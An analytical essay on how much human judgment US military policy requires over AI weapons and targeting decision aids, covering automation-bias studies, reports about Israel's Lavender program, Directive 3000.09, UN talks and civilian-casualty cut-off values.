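Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 Australian officer trainees operate a simulated remote gun. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The trainees still made mistakes that a correct label could have prevented. In one series, they were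 much less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera instead of a rifle. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may be why the trainees ignored the labels.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists behaved very differently. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

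The researchers had given the radiologists a reason to trust the software and the Australian trainees a reason to doubt it. Mammograms are probably also harder to read than a clip of someone holding a camera. An analyst who studies blurred images of warehouses using a program that is usually right seems closer to the radiologists' position, but may have other sources and more time.

Evidence on language models comes mostly from civilians. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. In a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, more training was strongly protective, though the sample is too small to establish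 the size of the effect. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added a language model's written analysis to another AI model's recommendations and found no significant change in people's accuracy or in how much they relied on the recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort.

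None of the three military experiments used a language model, and army trials of such models have had other aims. A trial at the US Army War College, described in Military Strategy Magazine, found that the models lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory. Those are serious weaknesses in a targeting aid, particularly if the errors appear in fluent prose, but the trial did not show whether staff officers would catch them.

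### The accounts from Gaza

The best-known claim about very short human checks comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a program called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Later retellings are sometimes broader. For example, a reader comment beneath Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that mentions reports that "many operators" approved suggestions that quickly.

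Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* relays further claims from the investigation that the military used the program to select more than 30,000 targets and that personnel ignored a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. Reviewing 30,000 people would take about 167 hours of work at 20 seconds each, or 15,000 hours at half an hour each.

The Israeli military denied the account. It told the *Guardian* that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also consider the reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were prepared to accept, in a footnote citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. Horowitz,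 a co-author, worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official.

Abraham's sources had first-hand knowledge but were anonymous, and the Israeli military had an interest in denying what they said. Timed records of each review would largely settle the dispute, but the military has not published any. The explanation about confidence levels is also compatible with part of Abraham's account. His sources said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred sample names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If so, commanders judged the program's error rate once, and officers then spent little time on individual names. That resembles the colonel's approval of the drone mission more than the commander's approval of a strike on the warehouse.

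According to an article in the legal magazine JUSTICE, AI has not changed the Israeli military's basic principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. That could be true even if the officer's account of 20-second checks is accurate.

### When an aid works like a weapon

Suppose a decision aid proposes 100 targets and ten of them are wrong. If officers approve every proposal, they attack the same 100 targets as a weapon running the same software. If they reject ten at random, they attack 90, of which nine on average are wrong, so the error rate stays at 10 per cent. Their judgment lowers the error rate only if they reject wrong targets at a higher rate than right ones. A rule that someone must approve each strike does not ensure that they will.

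A decision aid still differs from an autonomous weapon even when officers approve everything it recommends. A commander who learns of a bad strike can stop approving the rest, and an aircrew may see children near the target and hold fire. Human approval also takes time, which limits how many strikes a headquarters can order in a day. These safeguards weaken as approvals get faster and crews fire from further away.

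Directive 3000.09 doesn't reflect this overlap, because it leaves out separate targeting programs. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies' "red lines" have a similar gap, because they focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons and divert attention from tools that already help select and validate targets. Yet a weapon that is allowed to attack only one class of warship, in a closed area of sea, for one hour, could reflect more human judgment than a warehouse strike that an officer approved in 20 seconds.

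## Does the right amount of judgment depend on context?

American officials defend leaving "appropriate" undefined mainly by arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. They developed this argument at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which are held under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

### The American case in Geneva

Meier (2016) gave the American delegation's opening statement that April, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems). He objected that "meaningful human control" is subjective and hard to understand. He preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" because people deal with the machine throughout its development and use, not only when it engages a target. His objection applies just as well to "appropriate". People's involvement at other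 stages is a good reason to look beyond the moment of firing, but a policy could do that and still specify what people must do at each stage.

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the same talks, makes a fuller case. It calls "appropriate" a flexible term because there is no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment." The right level can differ between weapon systems, domains of warfare, types of warfare and operational contexts, and even between functions of a single weapon. For example, a drone might steer itself around a hill while a person still decides what it attacks.

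They also distinguished judgment from control. An operator may control every part of a weapon but exercise little or no judgment if they reflexively press a button to approve its recommendations. Automation can improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which gives people more time to understand the wider situation.

The American position has changed little since. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US delegation again rejected the term "human control" at a session in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". More than 70 states at the session supported a binding standard of either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

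The second of those phrases allows for context, so the two sides agree on more than their speeches suggest, but the United States still opposes it. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records the American objections in 2025 in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The United States objected that the term was new, that the law of war did not require it, and that states interpreted such terms differently. Critics have a similar complaint about the American phrase. They wrote in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 6* that it was unclear how much human judgment the United States thought an individual attack needed.

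### A ship under attack and a strike in a city

The 2018 paper gives missile defence as a case where less human involvement may be better. Its examples include Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at close range, and the Aegis and Patriot systems. A missile that appears 24 kilometres from a ship, flying at 300 metres a second, would arrive in 80 seconds. If the crew took 20 seconds to decide that it was hostile and another ten to approve the shot, it would have covered nine kilometres by then. A missile flying at 900 metres a second would hit the ship before the crew had finished.

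People on the ship still exercise judgment, but mostly beforehand. The captain decides whether to switch the defences to automatic, which direction they should cover, and what speed and course should count as a threat. Someone can also watch for a mistake and switch the system off, if there is time.

Now suppose planners have known for three weeks about a command post in the basement of a block of flats. They can watch who comes and goes, look for an hour when the building is emptier, choose a smaller bomb, or decide to leave the target alone. Each choice requires someone to think about the people upstairs, and the target doesn't force them to hurry. The ship would be sunk if its crew had to spend that long on each missile, but planners who decided in ten seconds would needlessly endanger the residents.

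The appropriate level of human judgment therefore varies, as the Americans say, and it can vary even for one weapon. At the time of the Patriot accidents of 2003, friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, so automated settings that made sense during a missile attack were dangerous much of the rest of the time.

### Why the law of war uses a standard

Proportionality, a central test in the law of war, is also a standard. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are excessive or how to weigh a family's home against an enemy radar.

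A fixed limit on expected deaths would often give the wrong result. Suppose staff expect a strike to kill three people in the house next to the target. If the target is a launcher about to fire on a crowded town, many commanders would consider the strike lawful. If it is a supply lorry that will be on an empty road by evening, they ought to wait. A limit of two deaths would forbid the strike on the launcher, and a limit of five would allow the strike on the lorry.

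Lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, so a sensible decision may pass this test even if the intelligence behind it later turns out to be wrong. A commander who believes, however sincerely, that destroying one lorry justifies destroying a street of houses fails it. Two reasonable commanders can also disagree about the same strike.

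American officials rely on this body of law when they argue against new rules. In a working paper for the 2017 talks, they called it a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. But the law of war also contains many specific rules. Armed forces may not use poison, for example, or attack wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting. The 2018 paper describes the law's broad principles as a guide for cases in which "no more specific rule applies", so specific rules can govern other cases.

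Proportionality also differs from "appropriate levels of human judgment" because it concerns the conclusion a commander should reach about an attack. An order about human judgment would concern how people reach that conclusion, including who looks at the evidence and for how long. A university can let examiners decide an essay's mark and still require two of them to read every essay. Similarly, an army can let its commanders decide what counts as "excessive" and still specify what they must look at first.

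### Whether anyone could write the levels down

The American argument shows that any single level of judgment would be wrong in some circumstances, but it doesn't rule out a written rule that sets the level for each circumstance. The right dose of paracetamol for a child depends on the child's weight, for example, and manufacturers print a table of doses by weight.

A conditional rule might let a ship's crew leave its defences on automatic while a missile warning is in force, provided that someone can switch them off. Another might require two people to examine images less than a day old before a planned strike in a built-up area. A third might require a Patriot battery to leave automatic mode when the warning ends. Any of these might be a bad rule, but none would require the same human judgment for defending a ship as for striking a block of flats.

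The Pentagon already writes some rules this way. Directive 3000.09, for example, waives its extra senior review for some base and ship defences. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) also sorts uses of autonomy into numbered scenarios. The third covers weapons that select and engage specific targets the commander or operator did not know about when activating the weapon. The paper does not set a required level of judgment for each scenario, but its list suggests that contexts can be grouped.

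Defenders can answer that there are too many combinations to list. The 2018 paper comes close to this when it argues that people control different weapons in very different ways, so lessons from one may be of little use for another. If each of the paper's five factors had only four possible values, there would be 1,024 combinations. At the invented headquarters, where a rule costs 500 to write, covering every combination would cost 512,000.

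Drafters would not need a separate rule for every combination of circumstances, because some combinations never occur and many others call for the same treatment. If cases differ mainly in the time available and the number of civilians nearby, four levels of each give 16 cases, which would fit on a card.

The defenders' answer is more convincing where an unusual fact overrides everything else. In an example from the 2018 paper, someone authorises an attack, and the two sides agree a ceasefire before it takes place. A card based on time and civilians would not cover the ceasefire. The drafters could add a line about ceasefires, but they would not think of every such fact. This is a good reason to keep a general duty of judgment alongside the card, but a poor reason to have no card, since most missile attacks and most planned strikes do not involve a last-minute ceasefire.

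In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes something looser than a card. Cook considers "meaningful human control" useless and potentially harmful unless refined, and suggests assessing three factors: time, geography and discernment. The right amount of judgment would still depend on context, but reviewers would know what to examine. They could still disagree about how many hours a weapon may search.

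The likely harm to civilians also varies with almost every strike, yet American targeting staff already follow a much more detailed procedure for estimating it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) divides the analysis into five levels, from an initial check to an estimate of casualties. It includes tables for different kinds of weapon and for population density, and requires analysts to qualify before they use it. Senior commanders must apply the method when they evaluate proportionality. The procedure specifies how staff prepare an estimate and leaves the commander to decide whether the harm would be excessive. It makes it hard to argue that war is too varied for anyone to write a similar procedure for human judgment, though it doesn't prove that one would work.

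### The limit on expected civilian deaths

For years the United States went further and set a numerical limit for part of the decision. Adams (2017) defines this limit, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, as the maximum number of possible civilian and non-combatant casualties within a decision-maker's authority for each strike. Staff estimated how many civilians a strike might kill. If the estimate exceeded the value, the commander had to ask someone more senior, who could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or even the president.

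The value limited who could approve a strike. It did not determine whether the strike was lawful, since a strike below it could still be disproportionate and one above it could be legal. The value also varied with context. According to Defense Daily, which drew on several people who had worked with the policy, it was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later it depended on the target, and was 30 for Osama bin Laden but typically zero for a low-level commander.

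Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told the outlet that the numbers resulted from a failure to strike the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, the first day of the American campaign in Afghanistan. Gersten headed the cell operating Predator drones, one of which had found Omar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because four unidentified people were standing near Omar, though Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and some months later Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, held a conference to set numbers in advance. By Gersten's account, the limits were partly meant to spare commanders arguments with lawyers.

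Casualty limits became stricter in the air war against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, where the value for most targets was zero for much of the Obama administration. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) explains that a value of zero meant aircraft could hit the target with no chance of killing civilians. That article already reported greater tolerance of casualties in April 2016, whereas Defense Daily dates the relaxation to the end of that year. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes an official report on a strike in Hatra, Iraq, which recorded the limit as "NCV = 0" and found that the strike had violated it. Comparing the strike with that number was simpler than judging it against a standard such as "appropriate" would have been.

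The Pentagon removed the cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. Its spokesman told Defense Daily that officials "did not find them to be either effective or useful", but gave no figures. In the same exchange, he argued that it was generally impractical to isolate how well a particular damage-estimation tool reduced civilian casualties, because so many other things affect them. If so, the same presumably applies to the cut-off values, which makes it hard to know how officials reached their conclusion.

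Gersten objected that a fixed number cannot account for confusion and split-second timing. When he expected to exceed the limit, he sometimes called General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, in the middle of the night to ask for a value of about 15. Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. Asking a superior looks like a formality in this account, but the account is one officer's memory and leaves out the strikes that he or others never asked about because they expected a refusal.

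David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero was far stricter than the law and harmed civilians by giving ISIS more time to commit atrocities. This is a serious objection to a limit of zero, but it has less force against a higher limit or a requirement to get a quick second opinion.

Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion and later advised PAX, a Dutch civilian-protection organisation, made a different criticism. He said that the military had not compared its predicted deaths with the actual ones, and that his team had relied on old census figures. A limit on predicted deaths offers little protection if the prediction is bad. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that ISIS had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know about the explosives,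 so his judgment of proportionality failed, and applying a cut-off value would not have revealed the danger either. Bad estimates are a problem for both rules and standards, so they are not a reason to replace one with the other.

Other experts wanted to keep the values or something like them. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought they forced commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians. The article does not include that evidence, and any comparison would be difficult because the limits loosened as the fighting moved into crowded cities, where bombing would probably have killed more people under any limit.

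Garlasco believed that the armed forces had replaced the values with a better system called civilian harm mitigation, a cycle of training, planning, casualty tracking and investigation. That system needs staff and money every year. In May 2026 the DoW Inspector General (2026), the internal watchdog of the Department of War, reported that parts of the department had ended funding for the system's data platform, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the staff who worked on it. The inspector general did not measure whether more civilians had died as a result, but the report shows that the broader approach was easy to weaken, which is a practical disadvantage compared with a number in an order.

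The military adjusted the values to the war and the target for years, and none of the people who spoke to Defense Daily complained that the values needed too many combinations of target and place. This is good evidence that officials can write conditional limits, but much weaker evidence about whether those limits saved lives.

### Can a number replace judgment?

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note for a Dutch government commission on military AI, gives a more general reason to distrust such numbers. Dorsey argues that armed forces increasingly translate complex legal and ethical judgments into statistical models and thresholds, such as the cut-off value, which can overshadow humanitarian concerns. She worries about decision aids because they produce such figures quickly and for many targets, so commanders may come to rely on the figures instead of reasoning about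 the particular attack.

Numbers could weaken human judgment in at least two ways. One is anchoring, in which an early number pulls people's later estimates towards it. A commander who starts from a limit of five may see four expected deaths as a small number and stop looking for ways to avoid them. The other is omission. A model may count deaths but leave out the loss of a water supply, and staff who work from its total may overlook that loss.

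Gersten's story supports part of Holewinski's argument, although he disliked the values for his own reasons. He recalled that senior officers wanted a definite number so that they could end discussion by telling lawyers to stand down, whereas Holewinski valued the number because it started discussion. Both accounts can be right, because a strike above the limit went to someone senior for discussion, while a strike below it could go ahead without any.

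A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike also doesn't cap the total. If a program proposes 50 targets in a day and commanders attack all of them, with four expected civilian deaths each, they can expect to kill 200 civilians without exceeding a limit of five per strike.

The size of the number matters too. The Lieber Institute repeats reports that Israeli rules in Gaza permitted up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking member of Hamas. American commanders hunting low-level ISIS leaders often had a limit of zero. If the second-hand reports about Israel are accurate, officers in both armies could have said that they were keeping to their limit.

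Dorsey's policy note is a legal argument, not an experiment, so it cannot establish how often people rely on a number instead of thinking. Her concern is strongest for rules that set an acceptable amount of harm. It applies less to an order to look at yesterday's images or find another source, because such an order does not replace the officer's own assessment with a figure.

### Context and decision aids

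For advisory software, the American argument is strongest for a department-wide policy. Such a policy has to cover both fuel forecasts and proposed air strikes, so a word as general as "appropriate" is defensible there.

At the headquarters that reviews possible launcher stores, only one of the five factors in the 2018 paper, the operational context, varies from case to case. The system, domain, type of warfare and function are the same for every warehouse. If the operational context has four possible values, the 1,024 combinations shrink to four. The break-even calculation also favours rules for these repeated decisions.

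An order for that headquarters could distinguish between a launcher that is about to fire and a store that will still be there next week, and between sites that are near homes and sites that are not. It could require more checking when staff have more time and when civilians are in more danger. The commander would still have to decide whether the expected harm was excessive. If staff started using the program to find individual people instead of buildings, they would need a new order, because different evidence would matter.

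The same reasoning applies to weapons more than the American statements suggest. If people control each weapon differently, a single treaty rule for all weapons would be a mistake, but each weapon's crew could still have precise instructions.

The Lieber Institute's article accepts that the American model may offer flexibility, but says it needs minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions, partly because of reports that officers in Gaza approved targets in seconds. Those officers were using a decision aid repeatedly for one task.

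## Do rules go out of date faster than standards?

An order that suits a headquarters when the commander signs it can suit it badly a year later. Defenders of undefined wording argue that technology changes faster than officials can rewrite rules, while a word like "appropriate" can apply to machines nobody had imagined when the drafters chose it.

A rule can go out of date when it depends on something that technology can change. Suppose the headquarters that looks for launcher stores tells its analysts to pass on only buildings that score 0.9 or more. Staff chose that number because in testing, 90 of every 100 buildings that scored that high were launcher stores. The supplier then replaces the model, but the order stays the same. If the new model tends to give higher scores, perhaps only 70 in 100 of the buildings passed on are launcher stores. With 50 buildings passed on each day, the number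 of wrong ones rises from five to 15. If the new model tends to give lower scores, analysts following the order will hold back sound targets.

An officer required to use "appropriate" judgment could adjust to the new scores, but only after learning, from somewhere other than the standard, that the model had changed and what its scores now meant.

### Definitions that lasted and definitions that didn't

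The Department of Defense took just over ten years to correct a concrete rule in Directive 3000.09. The 2012 text exempted some supervised autonomous weapons from the extra senior review if they defended "manned" installations, or defended "manned" platforms from on board. A gun that shot down missiles from a crewed ship was exempt, but the same gun on an uncrewed vessel was not, even if a supervisor elsewhere could stop it just as easily. The 2023 text extends the exemption to the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles and vessels, and to networked weapons that protect a base from another location. According to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, the changes reflected advances in technology.

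The definition of an autonomous weapon has lasted much better. It depends on what the weapon can do once activated and mentions no particular sensor, vehicle or type of software. Tan writes that the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that could find and destroy enemy radars, arguably fits it. So does the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous in 2025. The 2023 revision replaced "human operator" with "operator" in this definition. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* lists this change among the main novelties, but the glossary still defines an operator as a person. The definition covers weapons some thirty years apart, which is good evidence that precise wording can last if it describes a function instead of a technology.

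The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons has caused more trouble. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select "specific target groups" as well as individual targets, but the 2012 text did not define the term. Saxon (2016), in *A human touch*, called the line increasingly "a distinction without a difference". His example was a new American anti-ship missile, which the United States classed as semi-autonomous although it could fly hundreds of miles after release and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight. The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary fills part of the gap by requiring a group to be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank.

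Tan describes a case that the new definition still leaves open. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could have covered ten kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometres, possibly among vehicles that no operator selected. Tan thinks such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the choice of the formation. An older homing missile would seldom have raised the problem, because it would have missed tanks that had moved out of its seeker's view.

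"Appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't settle the case either. Drafters could settle it by adding a rule that a selection lapses when the formation disperses or when nobody has seen it for ten minutes. Ten minutes might be the wrong interval, but operators would know when they had to ask for a new decision.

Tan's other difficult case is "agentic warfare", a term from the company Scale AI for software that can "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". Such an agent might notice lorries outside a warehouse, request a drone flight, compare the new images with old ones, choose an aircraft and draft the strike order for a commander to approve. Tan says it is unclear where this software would fall in the Pentagon's definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike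 as a weapon system in its own right.

If the agent is not a weapon system, the directive doesn't cover it, so the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't apply to it. When technology moves outside the directive's list of machines, the vague phrase and the precise ones both stop applying.

### How long a rule has to last

The invented headquarters' rule breaks even at 300 uses, which takes six days at 50 decisions a day but almost six years at one a week. The table shows the rule's total saving over the standard, depending on how long the rule lasts. A negative figure means the standard would have been cheaper.

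| Frequency of decisions | Rule lasts 30 days | Rule lasts one year | Rule lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 a day | 1,800 | 26,925 | 273,300 |
| One a day | −405 | 98 | 5,025 |
| One a week | −444 | −372 | 332 |

Changing technology is therefore a strong reason to prefer standards for rare decisions, such as whether to approve a new kind of weapon, but a weak one for the daily review of similar targets. At 50 decisions a day, staff could write a new rule from scratch every month and still do less work than they would under a standard.

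They would also have to notice that the old rule had stopped working, which may be harder than writing a new one. Suppose a new model raises the rule's error rate from 10 to 25 per cent. At a cost of 20 per wrong result, the rule now costs 6 per target and the standard 4.5, so the headquarters loses 75 a day, as much as it used to save. A month's delay cancels a month's savings, and the errors are strikes on the wrong buildings. Frequent use spreads the cost of replacing a rule over many decisions, but it also increases the losses from keeping an outdated one. The calculation favours the standard because it assumes that officers with discretion adapt at once. If nobody tells them about the new model, they may go on trusting its scores too.

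### How often the models change

The Pentagon wants to replace its models quickly. Its AI strategy (Department of War, January 2026) demands "AI model parity". *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains this as working with suppliers so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also orders the armed forces to keep catalogues of their data and system interfaces up to date and to open more of that data to AI, so the information that reaches a program may change as well as the model. In June, the White House memorandum NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days to revise procurement so that agencies could bring in the most advanced models rapidly and from several vendors.

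The military can also lose access to a model because of a contract dispute. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful. President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic sued. Officers whose rule covers the typical mistakes of one company's model could have to switch to another company's model at short notice.

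These orders show what officials want, but a targeting program that needs its own security approvals may keep an older model for much longer than 30 days. Even so, anyone writing a rule for such a program should expect the model to change before the rule does.

### Keeping rules current

One remedy is to attach the rule to the human's task, as the Pentagon has done for its programmers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, effective 8 September 2026, that requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions. Developers must also treat AI-generated code as unverified input, whichever model produced it, and record the models and versions they used. All of these duties still apply when developers switch to a new model.

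The headquarters could also order an analyst to view the latest image of each building and find a source that the program did not use. That order would still work if the program changed from an image classifier to a language model. It could go out of date if a later program drew on every available source. Analysts would then have no independent source to consult, and the order would either block every strike or encourage them to pretend they had found one. But staff are more likely to notice that they can no longer do a check themselves than that a score of 0.9 has changed its meaning.

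Another remedy is to set a date for review. Under the 2012 directive, the under secretary for policy was to review guidance "as necessary" as technology advanced, and the text stood almost unchanged for a decade. NSPM-11 requires a yearly review of Directive 3000.09. It also requires the secretary of war and the heads of other national security agencies to review each year their related AI guidance, which should include guidance on decision aids. A fixed date is harder to ignore than an instruction to review "as necessary", although the department has apparently missed the September deadline for the first update.

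If a review costs as much as writing a new rule, a yearly review adds less than 0.03 per decision for a headquarters that makes 50 decisions a day. For a headquarters that makes one decision a week, it adds almost 10, which is more than either the rule or the standard costs per decision. A yearly review is also too slow for a rule that sets a score threshold if the model producing the scores changes every few months, and the old rule stays in force until someone finishes the review. Drafters could instead make the rule expire unless a commander renews it. The general duty of judgment would then apply until there was a new rule, but a useful rule might also lapse because everyone was too busy to renew it.

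Re-testing after each model change would catch problems sooner, but the Pentagon's wording on re-testing has become looser. The 2012 directive required a regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work, after any software change made once a weapon had finished initial operational testing. The 2023 version calls for "appropriate" verification and testing, and it requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon only if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those officials approved. In an October 2026 announcement on anti-drone weapons, the Pentagon told the services not to repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk" (*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer).

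Under wording like this, someone has to decide whether a change matters before testing can show what it did. That is difficult with a new model, which may make mistakes on different buildings than the old one did while the analyst's screen looks the same. For decision aids, a simple rule could count every change of model as material. With that rule, officials should at least know when to test, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

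The Pentagon may not have enough people to carry out a monthly re-test. KJZZ reports that officials on six of the ten projects in the Government Accountability Office's review had identified risks in using their systems in operations. The auditors also found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacancies in the office that helps teach its responsible-AI guidelines.

### How a standard can lose its content

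Saxon argues that technology will also make the standard obsolete. As autonomous systems get faster, armed forces will come under growing pressure to put military necessity and advantage first, until "appropriate levels of human judgment" becomes "ineffective and irrelevant". A force that waits for a person to decide may lose to one that does not. And if the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances, officers can always cite the enemy's speed as a reason for less of it.

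Imagine that analysts at the headquarters spend half an hour on each target in the first year, ten minutes in the second and 20 seconds in the third. Each year the commander says that the war has sped up and the time spent is appropriate to the new conditions. Nobody has to amend the policy or admit to breaking it. If an order had required analysts to find an independent source, they could not have followed it in 20 seconds, and the commander would have had to change it or tolerate open violations.

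The directive's key phrase has stayed the same since 2012, but the practice around it may be changing. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the news agency's reporting, says that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without a public announcement. The new text reportedly describes AI systems that can initiate actions while a human monitors them, whereas people initiated those actions under the earlier approach. It also says that the speed of future combat and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. However, it warns against relying too much on AI without human control, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that human judgment would remain at the centre of every targeting decision. This evidence fits Saxon's prediction that the human role can shrink while the wording stays the same, but it is a second-hand account of a document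 and can't show that anyone now exercises less judgment.

People can sometimes respond to faster machines by using their judgment earlier, as a ship's captain does when setting the defences in advance. Saxon's argument is stronger for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, since nobody can foresee everything it may encounter.

Rules can also weaken under the same pressure. A commander in a hurry can cancel an order or grant so many exceptions that it no longer matters. But a cancelled order leaves a record with a date and a name, while a standard can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it.

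### What this means for decision aids

The model inside a targeting program may change several times a year, but the analyst's work changes much more slowly. Someone still has to find out whether the building is a launcher store, how old the image is and who else uses the place. An order could define those tasks in its main text and put anything that depends on the model, such as the 0.9 threshold, in an annex that expires when the supplier replaces the model. Rapid technical change is therefore a poor reason to leave the tasks undefined, especially in a headquarters that repeats them 50 times a day.

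Saxon's argument also favors written tasks here. A headquarters can often slow its review of a warehouse or a bridge, but without a fixed minimum, the analysts' time is the easiest thing to cut. Agentic software could eventually take over some of the tasks, including choosing which buildings to examine. The order would then need rewriting, because a rule about how analysts check a proposal does not cover buildings the software never shows them.

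## How leaving the content to commanders works

American policy lets the armed services and their commanders decide most of what an analyst must check before a commander approves a strike on the warehouse. The procedures they write and the orders they issue determine what "appropriate" means.

### The case for local discretion

Armies often tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how, an approach called mission command. It makes sense when the people nearest the fight know things that their superiors don't. For example, a captain whose patrol recently drove past a warehouse may know that the lorries outside belong to a bakery. A directive written in Washington could not have included that detail, and if the captain had to ask Washington before acting on it, the answer might come too late.

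Commanders also have reason to be careful, since an unreliable weapon can kill their own troops. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the coming update of Directive 3000.09, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. He also thought Congress could help by writing the central role of humans into law. A commander's self-interest probably protects troops better than it protects civilians, because a strike on the wrong warehouse seldom hurts the unit that ordered it.

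Local knowledge helps less when a commander uses a decision aid. The patrol knows about the bakery, and the people who tested the program may know that it tends to mistake bakeries for launcher stores. The commander may know neither, and having discretion doesn't give them the testers' knowledge. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes commanders who must answer for AI recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit".

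Defenders of discretion also point out that an enemy can plan around a limit it knows about more easily than around a word like "appropriate". If a published order required an image less than a day old, the enemy could move its launchers whenever two days of cloud were forecast. If a published limit allowed five expected civilian deaths, the enemy could house six civilians above a command post.

Armed forces can deal with most of this by keeping the rule secret, as they already do with many rules of engagement. But outsiders can't check whether a secret rule is any good, and an enemy may still work it out by watching which buildings survive. An enemy who watches closely can also learn a unit's habits under an undefined standard, though.

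Loose wording is most useful between allies. Britain and Australia have ratified Additional Protocol I and the United States has not, but officers from all three may share a headquarters. A detailed American definition could clash with another country's law, but every ally can accept "appropriate". The Cove compares the American phrase with NATO's "judgment and care" and with "appropriate human oversight", from a November 2024 British Ministry of Defence publication. The Cove calls the three phrases "siblings" that rest on the same law but imply different procedures, training and records.

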